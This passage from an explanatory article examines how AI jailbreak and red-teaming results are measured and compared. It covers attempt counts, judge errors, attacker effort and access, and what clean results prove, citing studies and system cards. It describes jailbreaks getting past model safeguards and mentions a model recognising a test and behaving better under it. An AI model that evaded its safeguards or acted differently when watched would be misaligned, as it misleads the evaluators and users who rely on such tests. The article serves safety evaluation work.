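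Both rankings are correct. Model B is the better choice if the company is worried about people who ask once and give up, and Model A is better if it is worried about someone who can automate their attempts. The company would go wrong only if it used the ranking for one kind of attacker to prepare for the other, or gave the models different numbers of attempts. For example, fifty attempts on Model A and one on Model B would produce rates of 10% and 3%, while one on Model A and fifty on Model B would produce 5% and 78%.

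Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a reversal like this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, where they ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. The attack that was ahead after one attempt had fallen behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 75% of the requests, compared with 93% for the other.

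Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger swing on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack called Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and one called DeepInception on 32%, but Rewriting had up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception had one. When they allowed each attack up to five, Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. This change also reduced the number of separate searches Rewriting could make, so the number of responses may not explain the whole swing. They used only 50 requests and didn't repeat the experiment.

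There is less evidence of reversals between models or safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 on computer use with thinking, added safeguards lowered the attack success rate for one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate for 200 attempts was higher with them (92.9%) than without (85.7%). If that test had 14 scenarios, like the one for Opus 5, the difference at 200 attempts is one scenario.

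When the gap between two models is larger, their ranking can stay the same as the number of attempts increases. On the set of 1,130 attacks, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other rankings may reverse, which is a reason to check a ranking at more than one number of attempts.

### Comparing results from different numbers of attempts

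The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts at a single goal, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. Applying it to a study's overall success rate may not properly correct for a difference in the number of attempts between two studies, because that rate is an average over goals that may differ in difficulty.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan that shows how far off the correction can be. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt at every goal had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because some goals were much harder than others, although attempts that tended to fail together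 would have a similar effect.

Feng and colleagues developed a correction that allows for differences in difficulty. They assume that the chances of success on different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and they estimate its shape from a modest number of attempts at each goal. If ASR@n is the share of goals achieved within n attempts, they can then predict the share for a larger number, N:

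1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The number α comes from the shape of the curve. When many goals have almost no chance of success, α is small and the success rate grows slowly. Suppose that 100 attempts achieve 60% of the goals and α is 0.3. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the share of unachieved goals by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. That share falls from 40% to 20%, so the predicted success rate is 80%.

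Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions of the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. It assumed that each goal's true success rate equaled its observed rate, so it treated any goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts as impossible.

Both methods assume that attempts don't build on one another, so they fit red-teaming poorly. Model A's team was more likely to succeed on Friday than on Monday because of what it had learned in between, and no formula based on independent attempts can predict how the team would have done with another week.

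Two attack success rates can sometimes be compared even when they allow different numbers of attempts. Attacks achieved 3.1% of their goals against GPT-5.6 Sol with one attempt per goal, but only 2.0% against Opus 5 with fifteen. More attempts cannot lower that share, so Sol's rate at fifteen attempts must also be higher than Opus 5's. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have included some. Any such safeguards could only have lowered Sol's rate, so they cannot explain why it was higher.

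Readers usually need to see the results for several numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the success rate grows as attempts increase, and giving unmodified prompts as many attempts as the jailbreak gets. Researchers can rarely work out these rates afterwards because few studies keep detailed enough records, so Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments. If the company's red teams had logged each attempt's goal and outcome, the company could at least compare the teams' success rates after the same number of attempts. The teams would still have had different members and different goals.

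## How the choice of prompts and judge changes the score

Suppose the company repeats its exercise, this time using the same testers, goals and number of attempts for both models. The two attack success rates now estimate the same quantity, but the comparison can still be wrong because some of the goals may not be harmful and the judge may misread one model's responses more often than the other's.

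### Harmful prompts that aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak methods used 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of use that large AI companies' policies restrict. Even without a jailbreak, attack success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across the models, and they reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues wondered whether the models were really that unsafe, so they read the prompts. One prompt in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites' paid subscriptions work.

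They looked most closely at the ten prompts on political activities, which they compared with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. That policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying with one of the prompts would clearly have violated the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline.

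Most of the ten prompts ask whether a model *can* do something, without giving it enough detail to do it. One asks if it can generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, but names no candidate or group. Llama 3 said it could help and asked for more information, apparently taking "campaign" to mean a marketing campaign. It refused the one prompt that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce that policy.

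Harmless prompts can distort a comparison even when every model gets the same ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts are harmless, and that two models each comply with 5 of the 80 harmful ones. Model A also answers half of the harmless prompts, while Model B answers all of them. Their success rates are 15% and 25%, although they are equally safe and Model B is more useful. (These figures are invented.)

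*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with AdvBench, a popular set of harmful prompts. AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, and not every developer wants its model to refuse them. The paper suggests that prompt sets should include only content that most developers consider harmful. That would be fairer to the models but would leave out the contested cases that some buyers care about.

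### How a judge's errors change the score

A response can count as a successful attack in two ways: it is harmful and the judge notices, or it is harmless and the judge flags it by mistake. If testers make one attempt at each goal, the attack success rate they should expect is:

E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

- **E(ASR)** is the attack success rate the test would report on average if testers could repeat it many times.
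- **a** is the true probability that an attack produces a harmful response, under the ideal rule for what counts as harmful.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags.

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the expected rate equals a. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models, both with a = 0.5, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 responses from each model.

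| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses the judge flags | 380 of 500 (TPR 0.76) | 450 of 500 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless responses the judge flags | 80 of 500 (FPR 0.16) | 150 of 500 (FPR 0.30) |
| Verdicts that are correct | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model A looks much safer only because the judge is more lenient with it. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both models, so checking that figure would not reveal the problem.

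False positives matter more when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that catches 90% of those successes but mislabels 5% of failed attacks as successes will report a success rate of nearly 6%, and about 85% of the successes it counts will be mistakes. If the same judge mislabels only 2% of failed attacks on another, equally safe model, it will report about 3%.

Beyer and colleagues warn that repeated attempts make judge errors a bigger problem, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. If a judge makes this mistake on 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, then after 50 attempts at each goal it will record a success for about 64% of goals, even if the model never gives a harmful response.

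### Why judges err more on some models than others

The length of a model's responses can also affect its score. HarmBench found that attack success rates fell as models wrote more. Chouldechova and colleagues think judge error is a plausible explanation, since adding text to the end of a harmful response would rarely make it harmless.

Models also refuse in different ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, had an unusual style of safe response that both of their judges often misclassified as harmful. They rarely saw this with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

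Many judges are language models, and they may favor models from their own family. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known faults of such judges, along with a preference for long-winded answers. A developer that uses its own model as the judge could therefore make its other models look safer than they are.

The type of attack also affects the score, because some jailbreaks make a model produce nonsense, which a judge may count as a success. Huang and colleagues, whose method allowed 392 attempts at each goal, found that their judge flagged some responses containing no words, and they had to filter these out.

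Such errors can reverse a ranking. Using a judge that followed simple rules, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rate was 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

### How reliable judges are in practice

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and gave the 5.27 million responses to two widely used judges. One judge was consistently stricter, but the gap between the two varied by up to 24% between models, even among four built on the same base model. A constant gap would have done little harm to comparisons. Without human labels, the researchers couldn't say which judge was right about which model.

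They did find human verdicts for one published comparison. In 2024, Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. By Beyer and colleagues' reading of a graph, an automated judge found that o1 resisted 87.5% of them and Claude 78.9%, a gap that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In the human check, the figures were 92% and 90%, which chance could easily explain. The judge had underrated both models, but it had underrated Claude more. (Guan and colleagues also had larger internal tests, so Beyer and colleagues still accept their overall conclusion.)

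OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI (2025) reports that Claude models did about as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario after OpenAI accounted for the automated grader's errors.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. It compared the verdicts of four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses, which came from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better on average than random guessing. For plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model to 58% on another. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so using a panel of judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

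These figures probably make judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. To save effort, the researchers labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Their labelers also counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the information was correct, so a judge with a stricter standard for harm would often appear to be wrong.

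Newer judges also give different scores. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two judges released in 2025 gave success rates about 30% apart for both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Rules that look for the wording of a refusal take less computing power than a language model, but in *PandaGuard* (2025), a judge that used such rules gave consistently higher success rates than language models did.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports much closer agreement between judges. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged about 3,150 responses from a Llama 3 model in ten languages. GPT-4o labeled 417 of them unsafe (about 13%), and Claude labeled 478 (about 15%). These totals are reassuring, but they can hide disagreements that cancel out. All the responses also came from one model, so we can't tell from this test whether the judges would treat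 another model the same way.

### When people disagree about harm

The formula assumes that each response is either harmful or not. For some harms, such as stereotyping and hate speech, people disagree about which responses are harmful, so human labels don't set a single standard for the judge.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most in the middle and upper-middle of the range. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with about 27% for features of the prompts. The choice of raters therefore probably matters less than the choice of prompts, though it could still change a close verdict.

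*Just a strange pic* (2025) found that, on average, women gave AI-generated images higher scores than men did, both for harm to themselves and for harm to others.

If the company gave Model A's transcripts to one group of raters and Model B's to another, some of the difference in success rates could come from the raters. Using the same group for both would prevent that. The company would still have to decide whose view of harm to adopt, and a group with different views might rank the models differently.

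### Why benchmarks are easier to rescore

Benchmarks can have all these faults too, but testers can often fix them afterwards. If the company discovers that 20 of its 200 benchmark prompts are harmless, it can drop them from both models' scores. If the judge misread Model B's refusals, the company can rescore the saved responses with a better judge. The new scores are still comparable because both models answered the same prompts.

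Rescoring a red-teaming exercise is harder than rescoring a benchmark, because few studies keep detailed enough records. If a red team kept only a count of its successes, a new judge would have no model responses to score.

Rescoring complete transcripts with a better judge may not make results comparable, because the original judge's verdicts influenced what testers did next. Suppose the judge wrongly marked a goal as achieved on Tuesday, and the team testing Model B moved on to another. A better judge could overturn that verdict, but nobody would know whether the team would have achieved the goal by Friday if it had kept trying. Automated attacks that use a judge's scores to choose their next prompt have the same problem.

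### Checking and correcting the judge

Testers can prevent some of these errors by writing down what counts as success before they start and checking every goal against that rule. They also need the rule to measure a judge's accuracy. For a test of health advice, the rule should cover whether a dangerous recommendation still counts as a success if it comes with a warning.

Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and, where it matters, for each attack method. MLCommons gives similar advice about types of attack, because an average can hide the types that a judge often misclassifies. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone introducing a new attack or safeguard should check about 100 responses by hand. The sample should include some responses that the judge called harmless, because otherwise the check can't show how many harmful ones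 the judge missed. A sample that small will reveal large errors but could easily miss the difference between Models A and B in the table.

Once testers know the error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for Model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for Model B, so the false gap disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests and adds a margin of error. In one of its examples, narrowing the range of uncertainty to 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-labeled responses, no matter how many the judge has scored.

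To reduce labeling work, testers might measure the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Applying Model A's error rates to Model B would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 73%, which would widen the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can happen with real data, though the data came from exam questions rather than safety tests. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Reusing error rates across the two models could make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR is similar for both models, but warns that this isn't sufficient. Models A and B in the example would pass this check, since the difference is 0.60 for both.

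The correction also works poorly with a weak judge. A judge that is right 58% of the time on a balanced sample has a true positive rate only 0.16 higher than its false positive rate. The correction divides by this difference, which makes any chance error in the measured success rate about six times larger.

Researchers are developing more flexible corrections. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates a judge's biases along with the result the testers want to measure. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to reduce bias even across groups of responses that nobody identified in advance, although it applies to judges that choose the better of two responses.

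When testers make many attempts at each goal, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first. The company may not need any of these methods to remove false positives. Its original red teams recorded only 21 successes in total, so someone could read them all. Finding harmful responses that the judge missed would take longer, because they could be anywhere in two weeks of transcripts.

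## How attacker effort and skill shape the result

Suppose the company has fixed its prompts and judge and runs the exercise again. Model B launches soon, so its red team gets only ten hours, while Model A's gets sixty. Model A's team finds a serious flaw and Model B's team finds nothing, so Model B looks safer.

But suppose the two models are identical. Both have the same flaw, and a team working on either one finds it at a constant rate of 0.05 per hour. The probability of finding it within t hours is:

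1 − e^(−0.05t)

The chance of finding a flaw is 39% in ten hours and 95% in sixty. The company would see a flaw in Model A and none in Model B about 58% of the time, purely because one team worked longer.

A more skilled team has a higher rate. The table shows the probability of finding the same flaw for three invented teams.

| Rate per hour | 10 hours | 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 45% |
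| 0.05 | 39% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

The best team is nearly twice as likely to find the flaw in ten hours as the worst team is in sixty. Real teams speed up as they learn how a model behaves and slow down as they run out of ideas. A team may also have no chance of finding a particular flaw, however long it works, because nobody on it would think to look there.

### What a benchmark holds fixed

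Benchmarks also take time and skill to write, but their writers finish that work before the test starts. During the run, nobody has to come up with good ideas, and the program uses the same tools on each model and stops after the last item.

In red-teaming, the hours, the testers' expertise, the mix of people on the team and their tools can all differ from one model to the next. So can what the testers know about the safeguards, how much of the system they have access to, and who decides when to stop. (The number of tries at each goal can differ as well, with the effects described earlier.)

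### How long experts take to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured attacker effort by timing its own experts as they search for universal jailbreaks. AISI defines these as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

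AISI's experts always succeed, so it compares systems by how long the experts took. The top row of the table comes from AISI's report. The figures in the other two rows come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the same work by a member of AISI.

| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
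| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The same model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

AISI describes the top row as a 40-fold increase in expert effort. It credits companies for adding layers of safeguards, particularly against biological misuse, and for working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The bottom row shows how narrow that progress can be. Testers could judge the same model well defended or very easy to attack, depending on which kind of request they timed attacks on.

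Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and one difficulty is deciding which work to count. The ten-minute attack was already public, so the experts only had to find and apply it, while in the seven-hour case they had to develop a new one. If the measured time had included inventing the public attack, the gap might have been much smaller. But Davies also says that AISI's attackers have become more sophisticated each time the defenders have made progress. A better team probably attacked the later system, which would make the 40-fold figure too low, though nobody knows how large either effect is.

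Luck also matters more than one might expect. At a constant rate of 0.05 per hour, finding a flaw takes 20 hours on average, but one search in ten takes about two hours or less, and another one in ten takes more than 46. If testers time one search on each of two equally robust models, the probability that the longer time is at least r times the shorter is:

2 / (1 + r)

A gap of ten times or more, like the one between companies in the table, would happen by chance 18% of the time, and a gap of 40 times or more about 5% of the time. If AISI's figures each come from a single search, the difference between companies could easily be luck. The 40-fold gap is harder to attribute to luck, especially since a public attack worked on one system while the other required a new attack.

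Later figures are hard to compare with the earlier seven hours, which was for biological misuse, because they are for cybersecurity. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which drew harmful content from the model on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied. For GPT-5.6, released that summer, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These times don't show that safeguards have stopped improving, since AISI's experts may be faster at cybersecurity or the safeguards there may be weaker.

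AISI doesn't offer its times as a ranking. Its report says the work is not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a project that does rank models, by how much it would cost to jailbreak them.)

### Attackers who are weaker than their targets

People are hard to sort by skill, but researchers can measure how capable language models are and use them to attack other models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success rates fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers derived a curve that predicts the success rate against a given target from the capability gap between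 attacker and target.

Success also correlated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. This would make sense if jailbreaking a model resembles persuading a person, but a correlation can't establish that.

These results are a problem for anyone who tracks safety over time with the same automated attacker. If a developer tests each new release with one attacking model, the attacker's success rate will tend to fall as the releases become more capable, even if the safeguards are no better. The falling rate would be falsely reassuring, because real attackers can switch to a newer model.

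AISI's data suggest that the target model's capability matters much less when people do the attacking. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, the target models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. The two findings may be compatible, because Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker as well as the target, and skilled people may still be more capable than the models they attack. But if a company tested Model A with people and Model B with a program, the model's capability would affect the two results differently.

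### The mix of people on the team

Two teams with the same overall skill can find different problems. CSET points out that a developer's predictions about how its model will affect the world determine who is on the red team and what they look for. The team may therefore miss harms that the developer failed to predict. The testers may also poorly represent the people the developer is worried about, whether ordinary customers or highly skilled criminals.

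The company's original teams show how this could distort a comparison. Suppose both models give the same dangerous advice about a drug, and a doctor finds this flaw at an invented rate of 0.05 per hour and a security tester at 0.005. If everyone works independently for 20 hours, Model A's two doctors and one security tester have an 88% chance of finding the flaw in 60 total hours. Model B's four security testers have only a 33% chance, despite working 80 total hours. Model B's team would probably have the advantage in finding a flaw in how the chatbot handles passwords.

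Some red teams combine skill at getting past safeguards with knowledge of the subject being tested. In an account of its work with AISI, OpenAI says the team looking for universal jailbreaks in its biological safeguards included experts in red-teaming and in biosecurity. Someone with expertise in only one of these fields may be unable to get past a filter or to recognize which answers are dangerous.

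AISI's times are for experts, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. How much longer matters to the company, because most people who attack its chatbot will not be experts. The company can't assume that novices would take the same multiple of the expert time on every model, because one safeguard might stop novices but barely slow down an expert, while another might delay both.

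### What testers can see

Access affects the result much as skill does. OpenAI says AISI could use prototypes of the company's safeguards and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. AISI could also read OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse and see the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. For some tests, OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could examine the others.

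For GPT-5.6, AISI again saw the monitor's reasoning, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback on how OpenAI's filters had classified each message. Attackers outside the company wouldn't have any of this. AISI often succeeded within hours, but we can't infer from this how long those attackers would need.

A failed attack is more reassuring when the red team had extra access. If a team that can watch the filters at work finds nothing, an outsider with the same skills and time would be unlikely to do better. A successful attack is less alarming, because an outsider without that access might not have found it. If a company lets one team read Model A's filter logs but gives the testers of Model B no inside access, it should expect more findings against Model A, and it shouldn't treat all of them as evidence that Model A is less safe.

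Testers also carry knowledge from one model to the next. OpenAI says it works with the same outside organizations over many launches so that they don't have to start from scratch, and that they build up their techniques over time. This improves the tests of each new model, but the newest model then faces the best-prepared attackers. If they find as many flaws in it as in its predecessor, the newer model is probably more robust.

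Computing power is the equivalent input for automated attacks, and it is no easier to compare. OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, measured in hours of work by one A100, an older Nvidia chip. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, it reports about 200,000. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI tested Astra less, because it covers only one part of the effort and leaves out the computing power that the attacking models used. OpenAI also says that its attackers had become more efficient, so each hour achieved more.

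### Who decides when to stop

Suppose two teams test the same model, which has several flaws. One team stops at its first success, and the other always works for 60 hours. The first will report one flaw, perhaps after an afternoon, and the second may report four. Both counts are correct, but they differ because the teams had different stopping rules. A team that may continue until it finds a flaw will nearly always report one, because nearly every model has flaws.

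In practice, the launch date often determines when testing stops. OpenAI and AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, in which AISI reported its jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI tried again. AISI succeeded in every round before launch and expected further testing to produce similar jailbreaks. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific ones AISI reported. If the launch had been a month later, AISI would probably have found more jailbreaks and the safeguards would probably have been better.

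Developers also need to be careful about which result they treat as final. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 found a universal one that let the model solve 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards on. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the model solved none of them with the same jailbreak. This is good evidence that the repair worked against that jailbreak, but Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect it to work as well against new ones.

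AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but that figure applies to the system before OpenAI updated its safeguards in response. AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testers.

### What a finding proves

If testers can reproduce a failure, they have shown that it is possible. No number of clean runs can overturn this, though a change to the model or its safeguards can make the finding outdated. Reproducing the failure matters because the first sighting might be a judge's mistake. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if testers would wrongly confirm a failure 1% of the time, a confirmed failure multiplies by about 100 the odds that the model can produce the harmful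 output.

A single failure is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails, and can even be evidence that the model is safe. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model tested on a benchmark of 520 prompts. An unsafe model gives a harmful response to 1% of such prompts, and a safe model to 0.5%. The unsafe model would fail about five times on average and the safe one two or three times. If testers see exactly one failure, the model is more likely to be the safe one.

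How much a single failure reveals about a model depends on how rare failures are. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, both will usually have no failures or one in a small test. A single failure is then weak evidence that the model is unsafe.

### What a clean result proves

A clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, is informative only if the test would probably have found a failure in an unsafe model and probably not in a safe one. Kaur measures how informative it is in bits:

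bits = log₂ (probability of a clean result from a safe model / probability of a clean result from an unsafe model)

One bit doubles the odds that the model is safe, two bits multiply them by four, and three bits multiply them by eight. Zero bits leave the odds unchanged.

If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, it has about a 0.5% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure, while the safe model has about a 7.4% chance. A clean run is therefore nearly 14 times as likely with the safe model, which amounts to 3.8 bits of evidence for safety. If the company had thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then after a clean run it should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 7%.

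If the unsafe model fails only 0.1% of the time, it has a clean run 59% of the time, compared with 77% for the safe model. The ratio is 1.3, or 0.4 bits, so a clean run would lower the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to about 44%. Benchmarks can therefore give good evidence about common failures, and Kaur objects to critics who dismiss them entirely. For rare, catastrophic failures, the number of prompts needed soon becomes impractical. If an unsafe model fails once in 100,000 prompts, a benchmark would need about 139,000 prompts to double the odds that a model is safe.

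These figures depend on the failure rates used to define safe and unsafe models. If a safe model failed a tenth as often as an unsafe one, instead of half as often, the clean run in the 1% case would provide 6.8 bits of evidence. The figures also hold only if the prompts are independent. Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, which a model tends to pass or fail together. By a standard correction that Kaur cites, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide only as much evidence as about 153 independent ones.

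Adaptive red-teaming can provide much more evidence from far fewer trials. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It fails against 10% of the unsafe models and 90% of the safe ones, so failure is nine times as likely when the model is safe. One failed campaign therefore provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe, as much as a clean run of about 4,400 prompts in the 0.1% case.

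Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. A failure is then equally likely with either kind, so it provides zero bits of information about whether the model is safe. The table compares several of Kaur's examples. The campaign figures are illustrative and don't come from tests of real red teams.

| Test with a clean result | Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Bits |
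|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.9 |
| One campaign | 90% | 90% | 0 |

All three kinds of campaign have the same success rate against unsafe models. A red team that advertises a 90% success rate gives the company only one of the two numbers it needs.

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert starts from a bad idea and sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, all hundred may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires a different tester, or a fresh run of the program, with no information from the first. Counting each message as a separate trial would make an unsuccessful campaign look like far stronger evidence than it is.

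The number of bits needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator begins with even odds that a model is safe and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. By Kaur's reasoning, it should want 100-to-1 odds of safety, which takes about 6.6 bits. Three clean campaigns of the kind in the top row would be enough. A benchmark would need 915 prompts in the 1% case and 9,204 in the 0.1% case.

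### How longer searches change the evidence

More hours make a clean result more convincing, but they can make a finding less informative. In the earlier example, the team finds a flaw at a rate of 0.05 per hour. Suppose the model with that flaw counts as unsafe, and a safe model has a flaw that the team finds at a tenth of that rate. The table applies Kaur's measure to these invented rates. Bits from a clean result are evidence that the model is safe, and bits from a finding are evidence that it is unsafe.

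| Hours | Flaw found in unsafe model | Flaw found in safe model | Clean result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 5% | 0.6 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 60 | 95% | 26% | 3.9 bits | 1.9 bits |
| 600 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 39 bits | 0.1 bits |

Model B's ten clean hours provided only 0.6 bits of evidence. A clean result after 600 hours would be overwhelming evidence that the model was safe, but even a safe model would produce one only 5% of the time. The team would almost certainly find a failure in either kind of model, so the company would learn almost nothing from it about which kind it had.

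AISI is in a similar position, since its experts eventually find a universal jailbreak in every system they test. Recording how long each search takes recovers much of the lost information. With the same invented rates, finding the first flaw in the fifth hour is eight times as likely if the model is unsafe, while finding it in the hundredth hour is nine times as likely if the model is safe. AISI therefore has good reason to report even rough hours as well as successes. The comparison only works if the same team, or an equally good one, did both searches.

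### Finding out how good the red team is

To calculate the bits for a real campaign, testers need to know how often it succeeds against unsafe models and how often it succeeds against safe ones. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the red team also attacks a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behavior. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The success rate against safe models is even harder to measure, because testers must first establish that a model is safe. They can at least use a cautious upper limit for that rate, which gives a lower limit for the bits.

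A control will also make the red team seem more effective than it is if the model under test recognizes the test and behaves better but the control doesn't.

An older model with safeguards and a known jailbreak would be a better check of a red team's skill than the unguarded version of the model that CSET suggests including in every test of its guardrails. Getting harmful answers out of a model with no safeguards takes little skill.

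OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that four private red-teaming organizations looked for jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's policies and left the model able to do the task, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The result is more impressive because the testers were experienced, combined human and automated methods, and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. But it is hard to weigh because OpenAI's description of this testing doesn't give the testers' hours or their success rate on a control.

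The closest control is GPT-5.6, which four private organizations tested for more than a month. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, so teams like these do find problems in some models. But OpenAI described its criteria for a successful jailbreak differently in the two system cards, so the change from some findings to none doesn't reflect only a change in the model. In its own searches, OpenAI also found new jailbreaks in Astra that elicited help with developing cyberattacks, and it then mitigated them.

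The company could check its own teams fairly cheaply by giving each one the same ten hours with an old chatbot that has a jailbreak the company already knows about. It would not tell the teams that this chatbot is a control. If Model B's team missed the jailbreak, the fact that it found nothing in Model B would be little reassurance.

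## Why developers share no common protocol

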